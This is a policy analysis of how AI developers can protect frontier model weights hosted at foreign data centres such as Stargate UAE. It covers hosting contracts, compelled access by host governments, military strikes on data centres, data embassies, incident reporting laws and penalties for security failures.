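The extra delay comes from distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, and Abu Dhabi is about 11,300 kilometres from Virginia, so a question and its answer spend at least 0.11 seconds travelling. Real networks take longer. Someone waiting ten seconds for a long answer will hardly notice the delay, but a tenth of a second can make a spoken conversation awkward. An automated system that makes 50 short requests one after another would take about six seconds longer.

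A smaller model is a good compromise if it is little better than models anyone can download. It is easier to protect, because it needs fewer accelerators and can stay on one machine, but it is also easier to smuggle out. Copying out a 100-gigabyte model would take 80 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, and 100 days at one gigabyte a day. A developer that sends a smaller model because the site is less secure should therefore also set a tighter limit on outgoing data.

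A developer can make different choices for different users. It could run a smaller model in Abu Dhabi for voice services and for customers who must keep their data in the country, and send harder questions to a larger one in Virginia. Customers who can't use the Virginia model, possibly including the host government, would get somewhat worse answers.

Hosting the strongest model locally would not protect that government from being cut off. While the keys are in Virginia, the developer can refuse to release them after the next restart. To guarantee that the model keeps running, the developer would have to hand over the keys, and the government could then read the weights.

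## Contracts with the host and assurances from its government

A host that owns the building can get around some of the technical limits on what it can take, so the developer also needs a contract that forbids the host from trying and a plan for what to do if the host breaches it. The host's government complicates both because it can order the host to hand over the weights regardless of the contract.

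### Clauses in a hosting contract

Developers rarely publish their hosting contracts, but the threats to the weights suggest what a good one would contain.

| Clause | What the host promises | How the developer could discover a breach | What helps once someone has a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and uses | The weights stay in named buildings and run only for agreed purposes | Site visits, serial numbers, usage records | Stopping further misuse at the site |
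| Staff access | Only people on an agreed list reach the machines | Comparing the list with entry logs and cameras | Identifying suspects |
| Key control | The host never holds or seeks a decryption key | The developer's own record of key releases | Refusing further releases, which protects only copies that are still encrypted |
| Subcontractors | Every subcontractor accepts the same terms | Reading the subcontracts, checking names in the entry log | A claim against the host as well as the subcontractor |
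| Inspection | The developer's inspectors may enter without warning | The host turns them away | Preserving evidence of what happened |
| Notice | The host reports a breach or a government demand within hours | A whistleblower, or the model turning up elsewhere | Time to protect other sites and newer models |
| Deletion | The host erases the weights and destroys the drives when the contract ends | Witnessed destruction, though only of drives the developer knows about | Nothing |
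| Suspension | The developer may stop the service at once | The machines keep running | Limiting what else the thief can take |
| Damages | The host pays for a breach | Proof that the copy came from this host | Money |

The site clause should name the buildings where the servers will be kept. If it names only a campus or a country, the host can move the servers to a less secure building without breaching the contract. The clause on uses should prohibit the host from running the model for itself or its government, since anyone who can use the weights in place has less need to copy them.

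The key control clause is the easiest for the developer to monitor from its home country, because its own key service records every key release. But if the host forges an attestation, the resulting release will look ordinary in those records.

A repair firm that has a contract only with the host may have no legal obligations to the developer. The developer's contract with the host should therefore require the host to put the same access and secrecy terms into every subcontract, let the developer enforce them directly, and accept liability for what its subcontractors do.

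The developer knows immediately if the host breaks the inspection clause by refusing entry to its inspectors. The contract should let the developer withdraw the weights after a refusal. Otherwise the weights stay in the host's facility while the two companies argue.

The contract should allow suspension before a breach is proven, since proof may take months. Withholding the keys does not clear weights already in memory, so the contract should also require the host to switch the machines off on request.

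Cloud contracts often cap the host's liability for damages at roughly a year's fees, and to claim damages the developer has to show which site the stolen copy came from. The developer could make tracing easier by storing a slightly different version of the weights at each site, with changes too small to affect the model's answers. A careful thief might obscure these differences by retraining the model slightly.

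Suppose a stolen copy is worth $2 billion to the host, the contract caps damages at $500 million, and the developer has a 25% chance of proving that the host was responsible. The host's expected payment is $125 million, about 6% of what it gains. To deter the theft through damages alone, the contract would have to set damages at $8 billion. Few hosts would sign such a contract, and an English court can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

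A court order can still be useful if the thief is a company with customers and assets in a country that will enforce it, because the company might have to stop selling a service built on the stolen model. The order would be less useful against an intelligence service, which would have no such business to lose.

### When the government gives the order

A contract binds the companies that sign it, but a government that wants the weights can legally require the host to share them and punish it for refusing, even if the contract forbids sharing.

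If Emirati law required a host in Abu Dhabi to admit an official, the developer could sue the host for breaking its promise to keep officials out, but the host would have a good defence. Since *Ralli Brothers*, a 1920 case about a shipping contract, English courts have generally declined to enforce a duty that is illegal in the place where it must be performed. Refusing the official would be illegal in Abu Dhabi, so even a tribunal in London might excuse the host for complying.

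A contract can still make compelled access slower and more visible. The host can promise to:

- ask for the order in writing and check that it is valid
- challenge it where local law allows a challenge
- hand over as little as the order requires
- tell the developer, or ask for permission to tell it

A host can promise to compensate the developer if its government compels it to disclose the weights. A tribunal may be more willing to enforce this promise than a promise to refuse disclosure, because paying money does not require the host to disobey its government. But the payment would not retrieve the weights, and a state-backed host might consider it a reasonable price for them.

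Some companies try to get around secrecy orders by regularly confirming that they have received none. If the confirmations stop, the customer can infer that the company has received one. But a government could order the host to keep sending them, and a host that cooperates willingly with the government would do so without being ordered to.

Holding the encryption keys elsewhere gives the developer more protection, because the host cannot hand over keys it does not have. The host's government could still order the host to help attack the running machines, and confidential computing makes such an attack harder but not impossible.

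### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, is a good test of these clauses because the host is unusually close to its government. Varghese quotes the Abu Dhabi Media Office's 2025 announcement in *Stargate UAE*, which said that G42 would build the site, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Cisco would supply security and networking, and Nvidia would supply the chips. G42 probably owns the chips.

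Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). His two roles make a promise from G42 to report government demands much weaker, because the developer would be relying on a company he controls to disclose demands from a government he advises on security. This does not show that he would seek the weights.

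EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre division, expected to deliver the site's first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in May that the first advanced chips had reached the country, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). By August, workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside, a Khazna executive said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026).

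Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 18 November, with no power in use. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so the listing is weak evidence of how far construction had progressed. Epoch AI expected the first two buildings to start operating in December and the full gigawatt to follow around January 2028.

According to the 2025 announcement, the site would provide "low latency inferencing", meaning it would run models for nearby users. OpenAI or another developer must therefore put some weights there, but the announcement did not specify which. They could belong to OpenAI's strongest model or a smaller one.

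OpenAI's later deals in the UAE leave open whether it will run its models there. On 2 November 2026 it agreed with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to deploy AI across ADNOC's operations, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026). ADNOC will use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents. OpenAI could run the models behind it in Abu Dhabi or in another country.

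The US government has published only general security conditions for the wider UAE–US campus. When the Commerce Department announced the project in May 2025, it said that American companies would operate the data centres and that the UAE would strengthen its protections against diversion of US technology. The Straits Times reports that the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The law-firm advisory on Mondaq mentions "strict security and reporting requirements" for selected chip recipients but does not list the requirements.

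In November 2025, Commerce approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, again subject to security and reporting requirements. The public descriptions of these requirements mainly cover where the chips go and who uses them. They don't specify an encryption standard for weights or which Emirati staff may enter the server halls.

The US government may since have given up using export licences to set such rules for some companies operating in the UAE. According to EnterpriseAM, it announced in July 2026 that G42, its cloud company Core42 and US companies operating in the UAE could receive advanced chips without export licences. The Commerce Department can attach conditions to each licence it grants. If a company no longer needs a licence, any conditions have to come from the exemption itself or from an agreement between the governments.

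### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement was between the companies, which negotiated it in consultation with the US and Emirati governments.

Smith described parts of the agreement to Reuters in May 2024. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would therefore not depend on Emirati courts and could pursue G42's assets in other countries. This is a stronger remedy than most customers have against a foreign host, but Microsoft would still have to discover a breach, and the remedy would only be financial.

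Smith also said that a later phase could involve transferring model weights, though he gave no timetable. One option was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted-access part of the data centre for the chips and weights. This would help protect them from ordinary technicians. His description leaves unclear who would guard the inner vault, or what would happen if the Emirati government asked to enter it.

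The US government added its own conditions through the chip export licences. Axios reported in December 2024 that the Commerce Department had approved exports to a Microsoft-run site in the UAE on the condition that Microsoft keep out people linked to arms-embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations. This protects against China much better than against the UAE, since it would not bar an Emirati official who had no such links.

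Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to the UAE. In September, the US Commerce Department had licensed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400, under safeguards that Microsoft called updated and stringent but did not publish in detail.

Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. That suggests some closed-weight models were already running in the country, although Microsoft did not say which weights it stored there.

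Microsoft can enforce the 2024 agreement against G42, but it can also forgive a breach to save the partnership. Commerce can enforce its licence conditions against Microsoft even if both companies would prefer to ignore a problem. Neither the agreement nor the licences give Microsoft a way to make the Emirati government return a copy of the weights.

### Drones and missiles

Most clauses in a hosting contract are written on the assumption that the data centre will not be destroyed. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

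Amazon divides each cloud region into zones, which are separate groups of data centres, so that the region can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes took two of the three UAE zones offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there, which Amazon declined to discuss.

A second Bahrain zone failed in April. In July, the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have hit Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain again. Iran reported that cruise missiles had destroyed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

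Iran has threatened Stargate UAE as well. In March the Revolutionary Guard put G42 on a list of 18 potential targets. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they said showed the site, and two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops. In October, according to EnterpriseAM, the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and companies in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that aid military action against Iran.

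After a missile strike, firefighters, soldiers and emergency repair crews may enter the data center without the usual checks, and any encrypted drives removed with the rubble become readable if the key ever leaks. Destroying a copy of the weights does not in itself disclose them to anyone, and the developer still has the original.

A contract can prepare for an attack by specifying who may enter the site afterward, who guards the wreckage and who counts the drives. It should also limit the "force majeure" clause, which excuses a company from duties that war or disaster makes impossible. An attack may reasonably excuse the host for stopping the service, but should not automatically excuse the host for losing track of the drives.

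Amazon urged its customers to move their work to other regions. Moving weights in an emergency means copying them to another building, perhaps in another country, where the developer may need a licence and has to trust different staff. The contract should name backup sites in advance so that nobody has to choose one during an attack.

Four people told Reuters that the UAE would probably also build the rest of the campus as a network of data centres across the country, and officials are considering underground buildings and air defences. Stargate UAE, the first phase, should continue where it is. Spreading the sites out makes it harder for Iran to disable all of them, but if a developer puts weights at every site, thieves have more places to steal them from.

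### Data embassies

A government can make promises that a private host cannot, including a promise not to use its own powers. Luxembourg made Estonia a promise of this kind in 2017, when the two countries agreed to create a "data embassy". Estonia keeps backups of important state records in a Luxembourg data centre, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search the premises without Estonia's permission.

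The Gulf states have adapted the idea to attract foreign customers, and some of their laws would cover companies as well as governments.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Who makes the promise | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia–Luxembourg agreement | Estonian state data and the room that holds it | Both governments, by treaty | In operation |
| Bahrain's 2018 cloud law | Foreign customers' data, by applying the law of an approved home country | Bahrain, in its own legislation | Enacted |
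| Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law | Data centres or customers' data, by applying foreign law | Saudi Arabia, with a foreign government's agreement in some cases | Published for consultation in April 2025 |
| US–UAE AI partnership | Mainly US technology, against diversion | Both governments | Announced in May 2025, with few published terms |

Saudi Arabia's draft has three kinds of hub. A foreign government would have a "private hub" to itself. A company would run an "extended hub" under the law of a foreign country that had an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In a "virtual hub", a local provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia had approved.

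A US developer is not a government, so the second and third kinds of hub are the most relevant to it. An extended hub under US law might stop a Saudi official from using an ordinary local order to get into the building. But the draft law gives a developer no protection until Saudi Arabia enacts it and the hub qualifies. To qualify, an extended hub also needs an agreement with the US government. A developer would need to check the final text for exceptions, particularly for national security.

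If US law applied, access could still be compelled, but by the US government rather than the host government. That may suit a US developer better than it suits the host country.

A treaty is harder to abandon than a contract because the other government can retaliate. The UAE wants to keep buying American chips, and the United States could cut off the supply. That threat is probably a stronger deterrent than any damages clause, but it works only if the United States discovers a theft of the weights and is willing to harm a close partner over it. Legal immunity did not protect data in Bahrain from Iranian attacks.

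### What Schrems II suggests

European privacy law has already addressed whether a contract can protect data from a foreign government. Companies that send personal data out of the EU often rely on standard contractual clauses, which are promises written by the European Commission. In *Schrems II*, decided in July 2020, the EU's highest court upheld these clauses but noted that they do not bind the authorities of the destination country.

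The court therefore required exporters to check whether the destination's law let the recipient keep its promises. If the law did not, the exporter had to add other protections or stop sending the data. The court also struck down the EU–US Privacy Shield, which many companies had used instead of the clauses, because US surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

In 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, accepted strong encryption as an extra protection for a backup if the keys stayed with the exporter or someone it trusted in Europe or a country with equivalent data protection. The Board could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud company needs readable data to do its work in a country whose authorities have excessive powers that apply to that data in practice.

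Live model weights closely resemble that second case. The weights must be readable on the chip, a government can give orders to the people around the chip, and the host's contract does not bind that government. An encrypted copy of the weights whose keys stay in Virginia resembles the backup. A developer could use the court's method and ask what the host's government can order, how often it does so, and whether the host could refuse.

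However, the comparison fails in several ways:

- Privacy law accepts some government access, such as a proportionate warrant in a criminal case. A lawful order can still put a copy of the weights in the hands of people who may misuse or lose it.
- A company can often send fewer personal records or replace names with codes. A model needs its complete weights, so the developer can only choose a different model.
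- European regulators can order a company to stop sending personal data. No equivalent rule generally requires a developer to assess a foreign government's powers before sending weights, though the EU AI Act's duty of adequate protection may push it to do so.
- The Board wrote its advice before confidential computing was available for large AI models. A developer could argue that the technology now provides a technical measure, though the known physical attacks weaken that argument.

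Enforcement of the privacy rules was also slow. Meta kept sending European users' data to the United States for nearly three years after the judgment. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Two months later, the Commission approved a new arrangement based on changes to US surveillance rules, so companies could lawfully transfer data again. The US government's changes solved a problem that companies could not solve in their contracts.

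A later case shows that an exporter can be wrong about where its own data is stored. In 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly over access by staff in China to European users' data. TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store such data on Chinese servers, then discovered that it had stored some there. A developer that promises to keep its weights in named buildings could make the same mistake, so it should check its own copies as well as the host's.

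### What the host country needs

The host country also has reason to distrust these contracts, because the developer or the US government could stop the service. The Straits Times reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the completed Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. If it did, a shutdown could cut off much of the country at once. In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

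Companies have cut off customers abroad before. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services that Nayara had paid for. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

The UAE has chosen to accept much of this risk. Its ambassador said in May that the country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging, according to Khaleej Times. It also gave up some alternative suppliers by agreeing to cut AI ties with China.

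A host government can reasonably ask for notice before a suspension, a say in who may order it, and a minimum period of service. It may also ask for a way to keep running the model. Microsoft made a similar offer to European customers for ordinary software in April 2025, promising to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and let European partners use them if necessary.

Placing frontier weights in escrow would create another copy to protect. The developer could encrypt that copy and leave the key with a trustee in a neutral country, who would release it only if the developer stopped the service without a good reason. But the trustee's government could compel the release, and the host could read the weights once it had the key. An older or openly published model would be a safer fallback, though it would give users worse answers.

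The developer also cannot promise to keep serving the country if the developer's own government forbids it. Under a letter like the one Anthropic received, releasing the trustee's key to Abu Dhabi could require a US licence. A careful developer would state this in the contract, because an Emirati ministry that plans to run its services on the model needs to know that a US official could stop those services.

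## Reporting, withdrawal and penalties after a failure

A contract can give the developer the right to cut off a host immediately, but the developer still has to notice that something is wrong. It then has to protect the weights, preserve the evidence and notify the authorities, and these tasks can conflict.

Suppose a Californian developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice runs its best model at a site in Abu Dhabi. On Friday 8 January 2027, a supervisor at the host sees camera footage of a technician opening a server cage without permission. He tells his manager, who does not tell the developer. On Monday, the developer's staff in Virginia find that their key service released a key on Friday night, although nobody had scheduled a restart.

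### The first days

An unscheduled key release is weak evidence of theft, because a server also requests its key again after a crash. The developer could ask the host whether a machine had crashed, but this would alert any of the host's staff involved in a theft. Before asking, the developer should save its own copies of the key-release, login and network records, which takes minutes.

It should also stop releasing keys to the site before it knows whether the alarm is real. A false alarm may leave the site without service for a few hours, but every further release during a real theft could give the thief another chance to take the weights.

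Servers that are still running hold readable weights in memory. Switching them off clears the weights but also erases any traces an intruder left only in memory. Investigators often copy a machine's memory first, but here a full copy could contain the model. It is usually safer to disconnect the servers from outside networks, save the logs and disks, and then cut the power, even if that loses some evidence.

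The developer may need the local police to question the technician. But police who seize a running server give their government a machine with readable weights on it, so the server should be off before they arrive. The developer would also want to call the FBI and warn organisations that could be attacked with the stolen model.

Disconnecting the servers suspends the local service, so the developer should be ready to serve users from Virginia if their data is allowed to leave the UAE.

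The last step is to remove the remaining copies by wiping or destroying every drive on the developer's register and searching for unlisted ones. This could still protect the model if the theft is only suspected. Once a theft is confirmed, closing the developer's other sites achieves little because the thief already has the same weights. The developer would do better to fix whatever flaw those sites share before sending them its next model.

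### When a theft must be reported

In California, the theft of a frontier model is reportable only if somebody is hurt. The state's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, counts unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, as a critical safety incident if it "results in death or bodily injury". The Illinois General Assembly used the same words. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois also closely tracks New York's definitions, so New York probably has the same condition.

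Some summaries of these laws are misleading about what counts as an incident. Mondaq's article lists unauthorised access to weights as an incident in Illinois without mentioning injury. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes California's definition as covering behaviour that "materially risks" death or serious injury. A California State Assembly committee analysis gives the law's own, narrower wording.

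| Law | Must the developer report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline for a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it is a serious breach | 5 days after the developer becomes aware of it |
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably not | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | No | 72 hours after the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |
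| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Yes | 72 hours after the developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |

The Code of Practice lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. After its first report, a signatory must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer that has not signed must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under Article 55 of the AI Act. But the Act defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property, so the developer could argue that the theft of weights alone does not qualify.

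California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under both laws, a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured someone, so neither requires a 24-hour report when a thief is about to use the model for the first time.

There is a case for the narrow trigger, because developers probably face attempted break-ins constantly and an agency that received a report on each would struggle to pick out the serious ones. But the laws could have excluded failed attempts and still covered completed thefts. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 similarly covered thefts that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

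The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, drops the injury condition, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count. The bill would probably also replace the state reporting rules.

If the developer in the Abu Dhabi example concluded on Monday that a serious breach had occurred, it would have to report it to the EU by Saturday 16 January. It would not have to report it to California or Illinois. If the FRONTIER Act and its reporting system were in force, the developer would also have to report to the Commerce Department by Thursday.

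### When the host finds out first

The host in the example knew about the technician three days before the developer did. None of the three state laws requires a host to report anything, and neither would the FRONTIER Act. California's reporting deadline runs from the developer's discovery, and the deadlines in Illinois and the federal bill run from when the developer learns the relevant facts. The host's silence therefore does not make the developer's report late, but the developer may lose the model because of it.

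The Illinois wording is somewhat better than California's, because a developer that already has the facts cannot gain time by declining to draw a conclusion from them. But it does not require the developer to look for facts, so the developer still has no legal deadline for finding out what its host knows.

California and Illinois let members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would too. The host's supervisor could therefore report the technician directly. The state agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. The injury condition would still apply in both states.

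Under the EU's Code, the deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, and signatories should make it easy for outsiders to report incidents to them. EU law also covers some hosts directly. Under the NIS2 directive on network security, a data-centre company in Frankfurt must warn the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A host that operates only in the UAE has no such duty under EU law, so the developer depends on the notice clause in its contract.

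### Penalties and who can seek them

| Law | Largest penalty | Who brings the case | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export law, civil | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher | BIS | A breach such as an unlicensed transfer, plus knowledge where the rule requires it |
| US export law, criminal | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Justice Department | A wilful breach |
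| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | A missed report, a false statement or a breach of the developer's own framework, among others |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | A breach of the state's law |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach |
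| FRONTIER Act, if passed | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately | US attorney general, or state attorneys general who opt in | A breach of its framework or reporting duties, among others |

Export penalties look severe but may not apply to this theft, because the developer sent the weights to Abu Dhabi lawfully and it was the technician who took them further. BIS would have a much stronger case if Commerce had sent the developer a letter requiring a licence and the developer had moved the weights without one. Even then, BIS might have trouble calculating the fine, because weights that a company moves to its own servers have no sale price.

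A state attorney general would have to identify a promise the developer had broken, while the Commission could argue that the site's protection was inadequate. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

People harmed by someone using the stolen model cannot bring these cases. According to Mondaq, none of the three state laws lets private parties sue, except over the treatment of whistleblowers. Only the Commission can impose the EU fine. Victims could try an ordinary negligence claim, but they would have to trace their injury to a specific security failure at a specific site.

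The state penalties could have been higher. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have based fines on a percentage of a model's computing cost, according to ZwillGen. New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but the final law reduced them. The Illinois figures come from Carahsoft, a government software supplier, which says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties.

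The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and breaching an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. An order could stop a developer from running a model at a site that was still leaking its weights, but it would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy elsewhere.

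### No enforcement over weight security

As of December 2026, no regulator is publicly known to have fined or sued a developer for failing to secure model weights, and no prosecutor is known to have charged one. This is little evidence of whether developers are complying, because the laws are so new. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August, and the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's law is less than a year old, and to enforce it the state's attorney general would first have to learn of a broken promise inside a private company.

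In the closest criminal case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems. The case did not involve model weights, and nobody charged Google with failing to protect its secrets.

Even when cases begin, the public may learn little about thefts from them. California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2029 in Illinois.

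### Whether a fine pays for a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $50 million a year and remove any chance of a fine. Without it, the developer faces a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, or an expected fine of $0.2 million. A developer that considered only the fine would save $49.8 million by going without the safeguard.

An EU-sized fine, however, could make the safeguard worth buying. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, a fine of 3% would be $1.2 billion. A 5% chance of paying that has an expected cost of $60 million, which is $10 million more than the safeguard costs. But if the safeguard only halved the chance of the fine, it would save $30 million and no longer be worth buying on that ground alone.

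A theft also costs the developer money directly, through lost sales and a lost lead over competitors. If that loss would be $2 billion and the safeguard cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%, the safeguard saves the developer another $40 million a year on average.

A theft could also harm people attacked with the stolen model. If that harm came to $50 billion per theft, the same two-point reduction in the annual chance of theft would be worth $1 billion a year to them.

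| Who is deciding, and what they count | Expected yearly benefit | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: its own losses only | $40 million | No |
| Developer: its own losses and the $1 million fine | $40.2 million | No |
| Developer: its own losses and the EU-sized fine | $100 million | Yes |
| Society: the developer's losses and the harm to others | $1.04 billion | Yes, about 20 times over |

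Fines do not appear in the last row because they only move money from the developer to a government. Every figure here is invented except the legal maximums. The harm to others is the hardest figure to estimate, but it does not affect the developer's decision because the developer does not pay for that harm.

In this example, a fine does not need to match the full harm to change the developer's mind. The safeguard costs $10 million more than the developer's own $40 million benefit, so a $50 million fine with a 20% chance of being imposed would close the gap. The FRONTIER Act might close it by counting each day as a new violation. A 200-day breach would then carry a maximum fine of $200 million, with an expected cost of $40 million at the same 20% chance.

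The 20% and 5% chances also depend on someone discovering the theft. A skilled intelligence service may leave no trace, so the developer is least likely to be penalized for a theft by one of the most dangerous attackers.

A developer that reports a theft makes its own fine more likely. If a report raised the chance of the EU-sized fine from 5% to 30%, the expected fine would rise from $60 million to $360 million. Staying silent is also risky in Europe, because the Commission can fine a developer for failing to report. In California, a developer does not breach the reporting duty by keeping quiet about a theft that has hurt nobody.

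### What RAND learned from other industries

Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied how companies' behaviour had changed under other US security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health data, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. Between January and March 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time. Public data on security results was scarce, so the study is better evidence of what makes companies follow rules than of what makes them secure.

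The electricity industry's reliability standards were voluntary at first, and some companies did not fully follow them. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress gave the standards legal force with a 2005 law that allowed penalties for companies that ignored them.

Independent checks mattered at least as much. The US health department at first relied mainly on health-care companies to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some had not set up multifactor authentication. It now requires many of them to pass an outside assessment before winning a contract.

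These cases are a reason for caution about the promises in developers' frameworks. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, no state will require an outsider to check whether a developer keeps its promises about a foreign host.

The threat of losing something valuable can work better than a fine. The nuclear regulator can revoke a plant's licence, and a cloud company that falls below the federal standard can lose its government customers. The health department lists larger data breaches on a public website that the industry calls the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues thought publicity worked best where customers' trust was essential. California and Illinois will keep developers' incident reports confidential, so they have given up some of the pressure that publicity creates.

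The study also found that some companies had passed their checks but were still insecure. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security and found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses had received certificates. One expert told RAND that organisations under detailed rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that finishing the list has made them secure. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to properly assess how well companies protected electronic records.

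For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch three sets of binding rules and one voluntary option. Congress could make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. The government could instead require them only of developers that sell to federal agencies, or an industry group could certify its own members. The voluntary option relies on cooperation, such as sharing intelligence about attackers and giving developers access to government break-in tests. RAND rates the compulsory standards highest for security and likely compliance, but expects them to burden companies most. It does not pick a best option because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think the models are.

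Under the compulsory version, a developer would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours, even if no one had been hurt. It would usually have time to correct a failing before facing a penalty, perhaps 30 days for a critical problem and 90 for a moderate one. This grace period should make developers less afraid to report.

Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued, so a 30-day failure would bring a fine of $160 million. A 20% chance of that fine would raise the developer's expected costs from $40 million to $72 million, which would be enough to justify the safeguard in the example.

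### Rules that age

The main objection to strict rules is that they go out of date. For example, an independent review in 2020 found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical sites in more than ten years, and some companies it covered no longer found it relevant. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, so the government could no longer enforce it. AI security changes much faster. A regulator that wrote detailed rules for AI data centres in 2024 could not have planned for the attacks on confidential computing hardware, or for models that break into networks on their own.

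Flexible rules stay useful for longer, but small companies often lack the staff to write the security plans that such rules require. Some smaller firms have given up defence work because of the cost of complying with its security rules.

Strict rules can also discourage useful deployments. If hosting a model in Abu Dhabi earned a developer $30 million a year and the required safeguard cost $50 million, the developer would not host it there. Customers who could not use the model hosted in Virginia might turn to a weaker one on a less secure site. Delays in approving new providers under the federal approval scheme for cloud services similarly led some agencies to use uncertified ones.

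These costs are a good reason to avoid fixed lists of equipment and slow approvals, but a weaker argument against outside checks. The health department once had only 60 investigators for an industry of more than a million organisations. A regulator of frontier AI would oversee only a handful of developers, so it could review each company's plan for each foreign site and revise its demands as attacks change, although its inspectors would still need permission to enter the building in Abu Dhabi.
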